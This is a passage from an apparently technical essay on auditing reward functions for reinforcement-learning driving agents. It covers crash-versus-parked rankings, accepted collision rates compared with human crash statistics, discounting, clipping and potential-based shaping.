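The parked car would have a return of 2,290, higher than the crash's 175, so the reward function would pass. But the parked car's return would also be higher than the successful drive's 550, so the reward function would favor staying parked over driving. Knox and colleagues expected that other assumptions would not change their results. That seems right for most of the seven reward functions, but not for this one.

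The audit also leaves out discounting. This is generally considered correct in textbooks for tasks that end, but nearly all of the papers used discounting in training, which can change a ranking.

### If arriving still ranks first

Under the audit's assumptions, the successful drive has the highest return in all nine papers. A defender of these reward functions could argue that whether a crash ranks above or below staying parked therefore has no effect on the final agent, because reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and a car that can arrive safely gets a higher return by arriving than by crashing.

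This objection is correct for a perfect optimizer that can always reach its destination, but trained agents are seldom that good. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' agent completed 89% of its test drives when the destination lay straight ahead on an empty road, even in the town and weather it had trained in. When it had to navigate among cars and pedestrians, it completed 7%. In that task, it hit a fixed object every 0.42 kilometers on average and another car every 0.58 kilometers.

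These numbers show that an agent can finish training far from the best policy, in which case it matters how the reward function ranks the worse policies. They do not prove that the reward function caused the collisions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues offer other explanations, including too little tuning of the learning algorithm and the difficulty of interpreting camera images.

The order also matters during training, when an agent that can't yet complete a route has to choose among policies that fail in different ways. The CARLA reward function adds 1 for each additional meter and subtracts almost nothing for a crash, so the agent can increase its return by driving farther before it crashes, without getting better at avoiding collisions.

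A second reply holds even for a perfect optimizer. No real car can guarantee a safe arrival, so the choice is usually between staying parked and taking a risk. Suppose a car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Under the CARLA reward function, its expected return is

p × 1003 + (1 − p) × 501 = 501 + 502p

The expected return of driving is at least 501 for every value of p, while staying parked returns 0. If a snowstorm made the road so dangerous that 99 out of 100 drives would end in a crash, driving would still have an expected return of 506, so the best policy under this reward function would be to drive. The misranking therefore changes the optimal policy whenever a safe arrival is unlikely and staying parked is an option. If a reward function ranks a crash below staying parked, its optimal policy will decline some risky drives, though it may still accept far more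 risk than people would.

The flaw can also distort the ranking of a car that usually reaches its destination. Under the CARLA reward function, a car that always crashes 10 meters before its destination would receive 990 for distance and 3 for speed, and lose 2 for leaving its lane, for a total of 991. Suppose a more cautious car arrives safely on 98% of trips and stays parked on the other 2%, when conditions are bad. Its expected return is 0.98 × 1003 = 983, so the reward function ranks it below the car that crashes every time.

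## Finding the crash rate a reward function accepts

The reward functions of Isele and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues rank a drive that is certain to crash below staying parked. They could still favor a drive with a high risk of crashing, because the ranking test doesn't cover drives that might either crash or arrive. The audit's third check measures how high a risk of crashing a reward function accepts for a chance of arriving.

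The check relies on the continuity axiom, by which some gamble between the worst outcome, A, and the best, C, is exactly as good as the one in between, B. Knox and colleagues use the crash as A, the parked car as B and the successful drive as C, and write p for the probability of success:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

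The reward function ranks driving above staying parked whenever the chance of arriving is higher than p, so it accepts a crash risk of up to 1 − p per trip. In the earlier example, with returns of 10, 0 and −50, p is 50/60, or 0.83, so driving ranks higher for a car that arrives nine times in ten. If the return for a crash is −500, p rises to 0.98 and staying parked ranks higher for the same car.

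The method also works outside driving. B should be something the agent can get for certain, usually by doing nothing or taking a default action, while C is the result of winning a gamble and A is the result of losing it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game where the player can finish a level at once or try for more points and risk running out of time.

A risk per trip is hard to compare between tasks, because one trip may cross a single intersection and another a whole town. Knox and colleagues therefore convert it into a distance. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers the whole route, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half of it:

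kilometers per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

A higher number means a stricter reward function.

### The two reward functions that passed the ranking test

For the intersection task of Isele and colleagues, the audit assumes a route of six lane widths, about 20 meters. A successful crossing returns 0.8, the crash −10.1 and the parked car −1, so

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

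(0.835/0.165 + 0.5) × 0.02 km = 0.11 km per collision

This reward function ranks driving above staying parked even if the car crashes in almost one crossing out of six.

Cai and colleagues trained a system called LeTS-Drive to drive through crowds on maps 40 meters wide, and the audit assumes a 40-meter route. A successful drive takes 29.6 seconds and includes 18.2 penalized changes of speed, for a return of −31.4. The parked car returns −120, and the crash, with the return corrected for an impact at 1.35 meters per second, about −2,342:

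p = (−120 + 2,342) / (−31.4 + 2,342) = 0.9617

(0.9617/0.0383 + 0.5) × 0.04 km = 1.02 km per collision

Knox and colleagues published these values of p and distance, so they apparently calculated with the correct crash return and misprinted it as −515.71. Knox and colleagues had printed the same number in their preprint. A reader who starts from the printed return gets a much lower distance:

| | Isele 2018 | Cai 2019, crash at 1.35 m/s | Cai 2019, printed crash return |
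|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | −10.1 | −2,342 | −516 |
| Parked car | −1 | −120 | −120 |
| Successful drive | 0.8 | −31.4 | −31.4 |
| Indifference point p | 0.835 | 0.962 | 0.817 |
| Successful trips per crash | 5.1 | 25.1 | 4.5 |
| **Kilometers per collision** | **0.11** | **1.02** | **0.20** |

The other seven reward functions have no indifference point, because they rank even a guaranteed crash above staying parked. For the CARLA reward function, the formula gives an impossible probability, p = −0.998.

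Both distances in the table depend on the total penalty for waiting, and a larger penalty raises the accepted crash rate. Isele and colleagues allow 60 seconds instead of 20 in scenarios where the car cannot see all the traffic. A parked car then loses 3 points instead of 1, and with the other returns unchanged, the accepted rate worsens to one collision every 0.05 km. Cai and colleagues stop a run after 120 seconds, but their method does not treat this as the end of the task. The result would have been 3.2 km per collision if the audit had stopped counting at 60 seconds, and 0.14 km if it had stopped at ten minutes.

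### Comparison with human drivers

To judge whether these distances are reasonable, Knox and colleagues compared them with US drivers' crash rates. Their data come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which combines police-reported crashes from 2014 and 2015 with a survey of how far people drive. They plotted drivers aged 16–17 as the least safe group and drivers in their fifties as the safest, although drivers in their sixties had the lowest crash rate.

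For a third benchmark, a drunk driver aged 16–17, Knox and colleagues divided the teenagers' distance per crash by 37. They took this factor from Peck and colleagues (2007), who estimated crash risk at blood alcohol concentrations of 0.08% or more. The table converts the crash rates to kilometers:

| | Crashes per 100 million miles | Kilometers per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers aged 60–69 | 241 | 668,000 |
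| Drivers aged 50–59 | 315 | 511,000 |
| Drivers aged 16–17 | 1,432 | 112,000 |
| Drunk drivers aged 16–17 | about 53,000 | about 3,000 |
| Accepted by Cai 2019 | | 1.02 |
| Accepted by Isele 2018 | | 0.11 |

None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than the drunk teenager's. According to Knox and colleagues, even the strictest, by Cai and colleagues, would accept a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the teenager. The crash data suggest a ratio closer to 3,000. Dividing the teenagers' distance by 37 gives about 3,000 kilometers, or 1,900 miles, so the audit may have compared a distance in miles with one in kilometers.

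The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* (2008), a reanalysis of crash data from Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale, found that alcohol raises the relative risk for drivers under 21 by more than the separate effects of age and alcohol would predict, which supports using a high factor for this group. *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving*, a review, estimates that at a BAC of 0.08%, the risk of a fatal crash is 52 times the sober level for males aged 16–20 and at least 11 times for drivers in general. Using 52 instead of 37 would give about 2,200 km per crash, and using 11 would give about 10,000 km. All of these distances are thousands of times longer than the distance per crash that Cai and colleagues' reward function accepts.

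Knox and colleagues treat the teenage rates as very rough bounds on the risk that American society tolerates. The law allows 16-year-olds to drive sober but not drunk, so the limit should lie between 3,000 and 112,000 km per crash. This inference is loose, because society also has other reasons for letting teenagers drive, such as giving them the practice they need to become safer drivers.

The types of collision also differ. LeTS-Drive moves at walking pace, and the police never hear of many minor bumps. If they recorded only one crash in ten, the drunk teenager would actually drive about 300 km per crash, still about 300 times the distance the reward function accepts. Cai and colleagues' penalty also grows with the square of the speed. For an impact at 50 km/h, with the other returns unchanged, the same calculation gives an accepted distance of about 87 km per collision.

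Crash rates per kilometer can also mislead for Isele and colleagues' task, because intersections are among the more dangerous parts of a drive. The risk per trip can be judged without correcting for this, since few people would ride in a car that crashed at one intersection in six, whatever the average crash rate per kilometer.

### Working backwards to a penalty

The same equation can be used to choose a collision penalty. The designer first decides how many kilometers the car should drive per collision before driving is better than staying parked. For a standard of K kilometers and a route of L kilometers, the penalty must be

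P = (K/L − 0.5) × (G(success) − G(parked)) + (G₀ − G(parked))

where G₀ is the return of the crash drive before the penalty. Suppose the standard is 2,000 km per collision, near the low end of the estimates for drunk teenagers. For the CARLA reward function on a 1-kilometer route,

P = 1,999.5 × 1,003 + 501 ≈ 2,006,000

The penalty comes to about 2 million because the reward function gives about 1 point per meter, and 2,000 kilometers is 2 million meters. The penalty has to cancel everything the car earns between collisions. Route length therefore has almost no effect on the result. Higher standards need proportionally larger penalties:

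| Standard | CARLA penalty | Isele 2018 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A certain crash ranks level with staying parked | 501 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 km per collision | 2.0 million | 180,000 |
| 112,000 km (sober drivers aged 16–17) | 112 million | 10 million |
| 511,000 km (drivers aged 50–59) | 513 million | 46 million |

Isele and colleagues set the penalty at 10, which is more than ten times what the ranking test requires. But it would have to be 18,000 times as large to meet the 2,000-kilometer standard.

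The designer could also keep the penalty as it is and shrink the other terms, since only the ratio affects the ranking. A penalty of 1 with a reward of half a millionth of a point per meter is equivalent to a penalty of 2 million with 1 point per meter. But changing the scale does not make learning from these rewards much easier, because crashes are rare and dominate the average. If a car meets the 2,000-kilometer standard exactly and its return is averaged over 100 one-kilometer drives, about 95% of such samples contain no crash and average 1,003. A sample with one crash averages about −19,000. Some training programs also clip large rewards, which would remove most of the penalty.

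### The risk that the agent never moves

Knox and colleagues raise an objection to requiring human-level safety from a reward function. Under a large collision penalty, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive. It then gets stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a much better policy exists. A parked car gathers no driving experience, so the agent has little chance to learn the better policy.

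In traffic, the CARLA agent hit a fixed object or another car about every 0.24 km. With a penalty of 2 million points per collision, it would earn 1,000 points per kilometer for distance and lose about 8 million for collisions. The agent would have to collide about 8,000 times less often before driving scored better than staying parked.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a study of simulated drivers that learn by driving among copies of themselves, similarly notes that collision penalties can make the agent's estimates of future reward too pessimistic. It recommends giving agents enough positive reward alongside the penalties, especially early in training, and making them explore enough to find it.

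The objection concerns how an agent learns and does not show that a lenient reward function ranks drives correctly. If a car crashes every quarter of a kilometer, people would want it to stay parked, and a reward function is right to favor that. Knox and colleagues also point out that no fixed penalty suits all of training. A penalty low enough to keep a beginner driving is too low to discourage collisions once the agent has improved, but the true reward function is part of the task and should not change with the agent's skill.

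They suggest three ways to deal with the problem. The designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, add explicit shaping rewards by a method that does not change the task, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The temporary reduction in the penalty is a shaping reward, and once it ends, the best policies are those of the true reward function.

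That guarantee covers which policies are best, not whether the agent finds them. Under the CARLA reward function, driving scores higher than staying parked only while the collision penalty is below about 1,000 times the number of kilometers between collisions. An agent that crashes every 0.24 km could therefore start with a penalty of about 200. If the penalty then rose faster than the agent improved, the agent could still learn to stop driving.

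Some recent work on driving raises penalties during training for this reason. In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a simple simulator and then used it to drive two real vehicles on a test track that included off-road sections. Penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving started low and rose steadily over the first 2% of training, to keep the agent from settling on standing still as the safest policy. Training used no discounting. The vehicles drove 17.3 km at up to 33.6 km/h without human intervention.

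This result shows that an agent trained with a rising penalty can learn to drive, but several other features of the design could have helped, such as ending the episode without reward if the car stands still before the goal. The distance is also too short to establish a low crash rate, since a car that crashed every 6 km on average would still have about a 1-in-18 chance of covering 17.3 km without a crash.

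Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, tested schedules more directly. They trained an agent in the CARLA simulator in five stages, using one schedule to lengthen the routes and tighten the requirements and another to change the weights of the reward terms. Early stages emphasized progress, and later ones gave more weight to following the route, safety, smoothness and traffic rules. The final agent reached its goal in all 20 test drives on the longest routes. With neither schedule, the success rate fell to 55%, and removing only one also reduced it.

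The experiment supports changing rewards during training in general, but it does not test the collision penalty separately. In CORAL, a collision has its own terminal reward, outside the weighted terms. The factor on the reward for reaching the goal grows by stage, to 2.6 times its initial value. If the collision penalty stayed constant, the larger goal reward would by itself make the agent accept more risk later in training, the opposite of what Knox and colleagues propose. Saleem and Kim describe an earlier method, CuRLA, that comes closer to the proposal because it adds a collision penalty partway through training.

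CORAL also penalizes an agent for standing still for more than a second or two, except at a red light. This is a simple way to keep the car moving, but it lowers the return for staying parked and so raises the crash rate the reward function accepts. The longer time limit in Isele and colleagues' task also raises the accepted crash rate.

Raising the collision penalty during training may work largely because the early phase produces a good starting policy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) reports experiments on simulated control tasks and a mobile robot in which agents learned from a simpler reward before the full one. The first phase in effect pretrained the network, and the main benefit came from the better exploration that followed. If driving works the same way, starting with a low collision penalty helps for much the same reason as starting from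 a competent policy.

*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) describes a driving planner that begins with imitation learning, in which it copies recorded driving, and then improves through reinforcement learning. A further penalty keeps it close to the imitated policy. A planner that starts this way already knows how to move, so it should have less need of a lenient reward. Its reward is nevertheless lenient: the share of progress made if there is no collision, and −1 if there is one. If a full drive counts as 1, the three returns are −1 for the crash, 0 for the parked car and 1 for the successful drive, which gives

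p = (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5

The reward function passes the ranking test, but it scores an equal chance of arriving or crashing at least as highly as staying parked. Training the planner to stay close to the imitated policy may make it much safer than that, but the added safety would come from the recorded driving rather than the reward.

*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) uses explicit shaping for a mobile robot that must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. It separates the task reward from terms for the desired style of movement. To encourage progress along a planned path, it uses potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing which policies are best. Such rewards can encourage an agent to move without making a crash more acceptable.

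Knox and colleagues called for an experiment in which an agent learns successfully from a reward function that passes the checks, including the one for risk. Neither MILER nor CORAL was designed to provide it, and small crash penalties remain in use. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), an agent gets 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches. The penalty for hitting another vehicle has a random weight between 0 and 1 and grows with speed. At the maximum weight and 36 km/h, it is 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. When the weight is at least 0.5, a collision also ends the drive, so the agent has a reason to avoid crashing because it loses whatever it could still have earned. But a car that reaches nine waypoints and then crashes at the maximum weight and 36 km/h still earns more from these two terms than one that never moves.

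Another option is to stop combining safety and progress into one number. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, cite the audit's findings on risk and rank the objectives so that the agent considers safety before progress. Giving safety absolute priority violates the continuity axiom, because no chance of arriving could make up for even a tiny added risk of a crash. It also brings back the frozen agent. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a car might stay still just to keep negligibly farther from an obstacle. They therefore give each objective a tolerance, and when two actions differ by less than that on safety, the agent chooses by the next objective. In CARLA, their agents had fewer collisions and reached their destinations more often than agents trained on a single combined reward. The tolerance still determines how much risk the agent takes to make progress,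 but it can't easily be converted into kilometers per collision.

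## How discounting changes the ranking

The returns in the audit give a reward the same weight whether it comes in the first second of a drive or the last. Nine of the ten focus papers, however, trained their agents with a discount factor γ below 1. The discounted return of a trajectory is

G_γ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

with t counted from 0. At γ = 1 this is the ordinary return. At any lower value, the ranking of trajectories depends on when the rewards arrive as well as on how large they are. A crash comes at the end of a drive, so discounting shrinks the collision penalty more than the rewards before it.

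### Two discount factors

Knox distinguishes two discount factors that researchers usually write with the same symbol. The problem discount factor is part of the task and determines how to calculate the return when judging a policy, and therefore how trajectories rank. The algorithm discount factor is a setting of the learning algorithm that researchers lower to keep learning stable. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox had seen, the algorithm discount factor was never above 0.999 and usually no higher than 0.99.

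When the discount factors used for training and evaluation differ, the agent learns from one ranking and researchers judge it by another. Castro points out that this is normal in Atari research, where agents learn with discounting but papers report undiscounted scores. If researchers run one algorithm with two discount factors, they can't tell which resulting policy is better until they choose a discount factor for the evaluation. Castro wants that factor to be the same for every algorithm in a comparison. Muslimani and colleagues' score for reward functions also takes the discount factor as an input.

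The audit calculates undiscounted returns, with a problem discount factor of 1, the usual choice for tasks that end. Knox and colleagues treat the discounting in the papers as an aid to learning. That is a reasonable reading, but the audit lists only one discount factor per paper, so it is unclear whether the discounting was also meant to be part of the task. Undiscounted returns test the ranking by which people would judge a finished drive, but not the discounted ranking from which the agents learned.

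### The same rewards in a different order

In an example from Knox's lecture, an agent chooses between two loops, over and over, forever. The left loop gives +1 on its first step and 0 on its second. The right loop gives 0 and then +2. One circuit is worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so the right loop ranks higher if γ is above 0.5 and the left loop if it is below. The switching point depends on the task. It is 1/3 in an example in *Reward Tweaking* (2020) and about 0.80 in one from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

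A drive that ends in a crash can move up the ranking in the same way. Suppose a car earns +1 per 0.1-second step for 1,000 steps and then crashes, which earns −2,000. A parked car earns 0.

| γ | Rewards before the crash | Crash | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 |
| 0.999 | 632 | −735 | −103 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −0.09 | 99.9 |

Without discounting, the drive ranks well below staying parked. At γ = 0.99, it ranks above staying parked, and the penalty would have to exceed 2.3 million to reverse this. The ranking changes at about γ = 0.9987.

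Even with this reversal, a drive that stops safely just before the collision ranks above the one that crashes, because it keeps the rewards and avoids the penalty. Discounting is dangerous for early decisions that the car cannot undo, such as setting out with failing brakes. If the crash is 100 seconds away, discounting reduces a penalty of 2,000 to 0.09 at the time of that decision.

### How quickly later rewards lose their value

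Knox recommends calculating how far away a reward must be to lose 90% of its value:

time to 10% = (log 0.1 / log γ) × length of a time step

With steps of 0.1 seconds, discounting reduces a reward to a tenth of its value after 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 22.9 seconds at 0.99 and about 230 seconds at 0.999. Each further tenfold reduction takes the same time, so at 0.99 a reward 46 seconds away keeps 1% of its value, and one 69 seconds away keeps 0.1%.

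The next table applies the formula to the focus papers. The last two columns show when the crash happens in the audit's test drive and how much of the collision penalty remains after discounting to the start of the drive. The step length for Min and colleagues is the audit's assumption.

| Focus paper | γ | Time step | Time to 10% | Time of crash | Penalty remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy 2017 | 0.99 (probably) | 0.1 s | 23 s | 30 s | 5% |
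| Isele 2018 | 0.99 | 0.2 s | 46 s | 2 s | 90% |
| Jaritz 2018 | 0.99 | 0.033 s | 7.6 s | 244 s | No penalty |
| Liang 2018 | 0.9 | 0.1 s | 2.2 s | 30 s | 2 × 10⁻¹²% |
| Cai 2019 | 1 | 0.1 s | Never | 15 s | 100% |
| Chen 2019 | 0.99 | 0.4 s | 92 s | 12.5 s | 73% |
| Huegle 2019 | 0.99 | 2 s | 458 s | No crash | No penalty |
| Min 2019 | 0.99 | 0.033 s | 7.6 s | 22.5 s | 0.1% |
| Toromanoff 2020 | 0.99 | 0.1 s | 23 s | 60 s | 0.2% |
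| Wang 2020 | 0.99 | 1 s | 229 s | 30 s | 74% |

Eight papers use γ = 0.99, but the time for a reward's weight to fall to 10% ranges from 7.6 seconds to 7.6 minutes because the steps differ in length. Chen and colleagues discount once per decision, every 0.4 seconds. If they had discounted at every 0.1-second simulator step, that time would have been 23 seconds instead of 92.

Recalculating the audit's returns with each paper's own discount factor changes none of the nine results if the other assumptions stay the same. The seven reward functions that rank the crash above the parked car still do so, and most now need a far larger collision penalty to pass. The required penalty rises from 501 to about 3,300 for the CARLA reward function, from 684 to nearly 90,000 for Min and colleagues' function, and from 17,000 to about 3 × 10¹⁶ for Liang and colleagues' function. With γ = 0.9 and steps of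 0.1 seconds, the collision penalty has practically no influence on a decision made half a minute before the crash.

Discounting slightly improves the result for Isele and colleagues. At γ = 0.99, the parked car scores −0.63 and the crash −9.2. The accepted crash rate falls from one per 0.11 km to one per 0.14 km. The result also no longer depends on the time limit, because the discounted penalties of 0.01 per step add up to at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, however long the car waits.

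### Clipping

Learning algorithms can also change a reward function by clipping it. Many Atari experiments, for example, limit every reward to between −1 and 1. Castro explains that clipping lets researchers use the same learning rate and other settings for all the games, even though their scores vary widely.

Unlike rescaling, clipping shrinks only the large rewards, so it can change the ranking. In Knox's example, a reward function gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If a parked car scores 0, driving ranks above staying parked only when the chance of a crash is below about one in a million. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 changes the collision reward to −1, so driving ranks higher whenever the car is more likely to arrive than to crash.

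Clipping would also undo most of the safety in Isele and colleagues' reward function. Nothing in the audit suggests that they used it, but if they had, the collision penalty of 10 would have become 1. The three returns would then be −1.09 for the crash, −1 for the parked car and 0.8 for the successful drive. The indifference point would be

p = (−1 + 1.09) / (0.8 + 1.09) = 0.05

The reward function would still pass the ranking test, but it would favor driving even if 19 out of 20 crossings ended in a crash. An auditor who checks only the published formula would miss this, but could catch it by repeating the calculation with the clipped rewards that the algorithm receives.

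### Tasks that end

Knox advises leaving the problem discount factor at 1 in every episodic task (one that ends). The return in such a task is finite without discounting, so the main mathematical reason to discount doesn't apply. People also don't seem to reduce the value of outcomes by a fixed percentage per step when judging them, and a discounted return is harder to interpret.

Both problems appear in the grid task with a reward of −1 per step, where the undiscounted return measures travel time. At γ = 0.99, the return cannot fall below −100, so very slow trips all score about the same. A route that always takes 200 steps has a discounted return of −86.6. A route that takes 20 steps half the time and 1,000 steps the other half averages −59.1. The second route ranks higher, although it takes 510 steps on average.

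Discounting can even make it optimal never to reach the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026) describes a robot on a line of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A step toward the goal costs 1 from position 0, 2 from position 1, and so on, for a total of 15. The robot can also stay at position 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total cost of staying is infinite. At γ = 0.9, staying costs 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and going to the goal costs 11.4, so the best policy is to stay. Going to the goal becomes the better policy above about γ = 0.916.

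Georgiev and colleagues conclude that engineers should measure costs in real quantities, such as time or energy, and end the task when the robot reaches its goal. They accept that discounting may suit highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but consider it dangerous in robotics.

One argument for discounting is that it encourages speed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that receives a reward only at the goal. Discounting lowers this agent's return with every wasted step, whereas without it the return would be the same however long the agent took. A designer can get the same effect by subtracting a fixed amount per step, as Isele and colleagues do. This makes the penalty for delay explicit and constant, while a discount factor also reduces the weight of every later collision.

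### Tasks that never end

Continuing tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data center, are a harder case. They have no natural end, so the total reward can grow without limit, and discounting keeps it finite. Huegle and colleagues' lane-changing task is the only continuing task in the focus papers.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting does not provide a proper objective. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted return from any state. Such a policy always exists if the agent can store a separate choice for every state. Large tasks have too many states for that, so the agent uses an approximation, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies and may not be able to represent the optimal one. Among the policies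 it can represent, one may do better from some states and another from others, and the definition then does not determine which is better.

An obvious repair is to compare policies by their average discounted return from the starting states. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the beginning of a task that never ends, since the agent may never see those states again. They consider weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends in it, written d(s). This gives

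Σₛ d(s) v(s) = r̄ / (1 − γ)

where v(s) is the expected discounted return from state s and r̄ is the average reward per step. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so the discount factor no longer affects the ranking. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing the average reward directly. In the two-loop example, the right loop averages 1 per step and the left loop 0.5, so the right loop always ranks higher.

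Average reward also has a weakness, because an event that happens only a few times in an endless task does not affect the average. If a car crashes once and the simulator then puts it back on the road to drive forever, its average reward is the same as if it had never crashed. For driving, it is safer to end the task at a crash, which makes the task episodic again.

Another possible repair is to raise γ until the right policy ranks first under discounting. For any task with finitely many states and actions, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every γ between it and 1, the best discounted policy also has the highest average reward. But the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that no single γ below 1 works for all tasks.

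### Why researchers still discount

Knox's advice leaves researchers free to discount inside the learning algorithm, and they have good reasons to. Most algorithms estimate the future return from each state and improve the estimates step by step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, each exact update brings the estimates closer to the correct values, which guarantees that basic planning methods converge. Deep learning has no such general guarantee, but lower discount factors still tend to make it more stable.

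*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested four widely used algorithms on simulated robots and compared their reward per step without discounting. Overall, the algorithms performed much worse on this measure with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 than with 0.99. On a swimming task, however, three of the four improved at 0.999, two of them by roughly 700%.

Other work finds a similar trade-off. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. Higher discount factors helped them plan over long periods but made learning less stable. *EVAL* (2025) notes that the computation needed for discounted methods grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − γ), so raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by ten. But a discount factor chosen to save computation can lower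 the reward the agent finally earns.

Some algorithms don't follow even the discounted objective exactly. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that should raise its expected return. Under a discounted objective, these updates should give less weight to states the agent reaches later, but common implementations weight all visited states equally. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the resulting updates still lead to the best discounted return in some simple settings. For more general policies, it gives an error bound that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

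An agent that learns a discounted task perfectly can still fall short of the best total return. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) derive an upper bound on the total return an agent can lose by learning from discounted rewards. One term of the bound grows with 1 − γ and with the length of the longest trajectory, and perfect learning does not remove it.

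They also construct a task in which the best discounted policy goes around a loop forever, losing a little reward each time, although it could end the episode with a total reward of −2. This happens for every γ below 1, but only because one of the rewards in the loop equals γ and so changes with it. If that reward stayed at 0.99, looping would rank above ending the episode at γ = 0.99 but below it at γ = 0.999. The example therefore does not show that raising the discount factor fails to correct the ranking when the reward function is fixed.

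Yin and colleagues propose changing the training rewards when a higher discount factor would make learning too unstable. Their method adjusts the rewards in recorded trajectories so that a trajectory with a higher total return also has a higher discounted return. In their experiments, this made the algorithms less sensitive to the discount factor and improved performance on tasks with long trajectories. The adjusted rewards are used only for training, and success is still measured with the original reward function.

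## Finding terms that reward a way of driving, and the loopholes they open

Yin and colleagues keep two sets of rewards, one for training an agent and one for judging it. Most of the driving papers use a single reward function for both. Some of its terms measure outcomes, such as arriving or hitting something, and these make up the true reward. The others are shaping reward, which guides learning by encouraging a way of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, that the designer expects to lead to good outcomes.

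The audit's check for unsafe shaping takes three steps:

1. Mark each term as an outcome or as advice on how to drive.
2. For each piece of advice, look for a guarantee that it leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer may have used a method with a proof or given a convincing argument for this particular task.
3. If there is no guarantee, the reward function fails. The designer can remove the advice, or define it separately from the true reward, make it safe and report both returns.

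Knox states the rule behind the check as "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the same advice in their standard textbook, as do Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in theirs. Sutton and Barto add that designers should build any knowledge of good behavior into the agent's starting policy or its first estimates of future reward.

The check puts the burden of proof on the designer. Knox calls shaping unsafe if nobody has tried to establish that it is safe, so a reward function can fail the check even if nobody has shown that its shaping does harm.

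### Why designers shape rewards

Shaping often helps an agent learn. Evans, Trumpp and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing*, trained agents to race simulated model cars. Every agent received 1 for finishing a lap and −1 for crashing, plus one of three rewards at each step:

| Reward at each step | Average share of a lap completed after training |
|---|---|
| Progress along the track | About 50% |
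| Speed along the track, minus distance from the center line | About 70% |
| Similarity to the actions of a conventional racing planner | About 90% |

Of the three rewards, progress is the closest to a plain outcome, and agents trained on it learned the least in the 50,000 training steps. The imitation reward worked best, but it is highest when the agent copies the planner exactly, so an agent that found a faster line would lose reward by taking it. The trained agent had not reached that limit, since it took 19.9 seconds to lap the Austrian track and the planner took 16.8.

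A progress reward can also work very well. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) used one in the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, and their agent beat the best laps of more than 50,000 human drivers.

### Shaping that leaves the ranking unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add advice without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number, its potential Φ(s), which is higher for more promising states. A step from s to s′ then adds this shaping reward:

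F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses that reward when it moves back, so it can't increase its total by going around in circles.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this works by adding up the shaping rewards along a trajectory from s₀ to s_N:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Φ(s₀) is the same for all trajectories that begin in s₀. Only γᴺΦ(s_N) can affect the ranking, and it disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a trajectory ends. Shaping then changes the return of every trajectory from a given start by the same amount, which preserves the whole ranking as well as the best policy.

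Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that potential-based shaping also leaves the best action in each state unchanged, because it lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same Φ(s).

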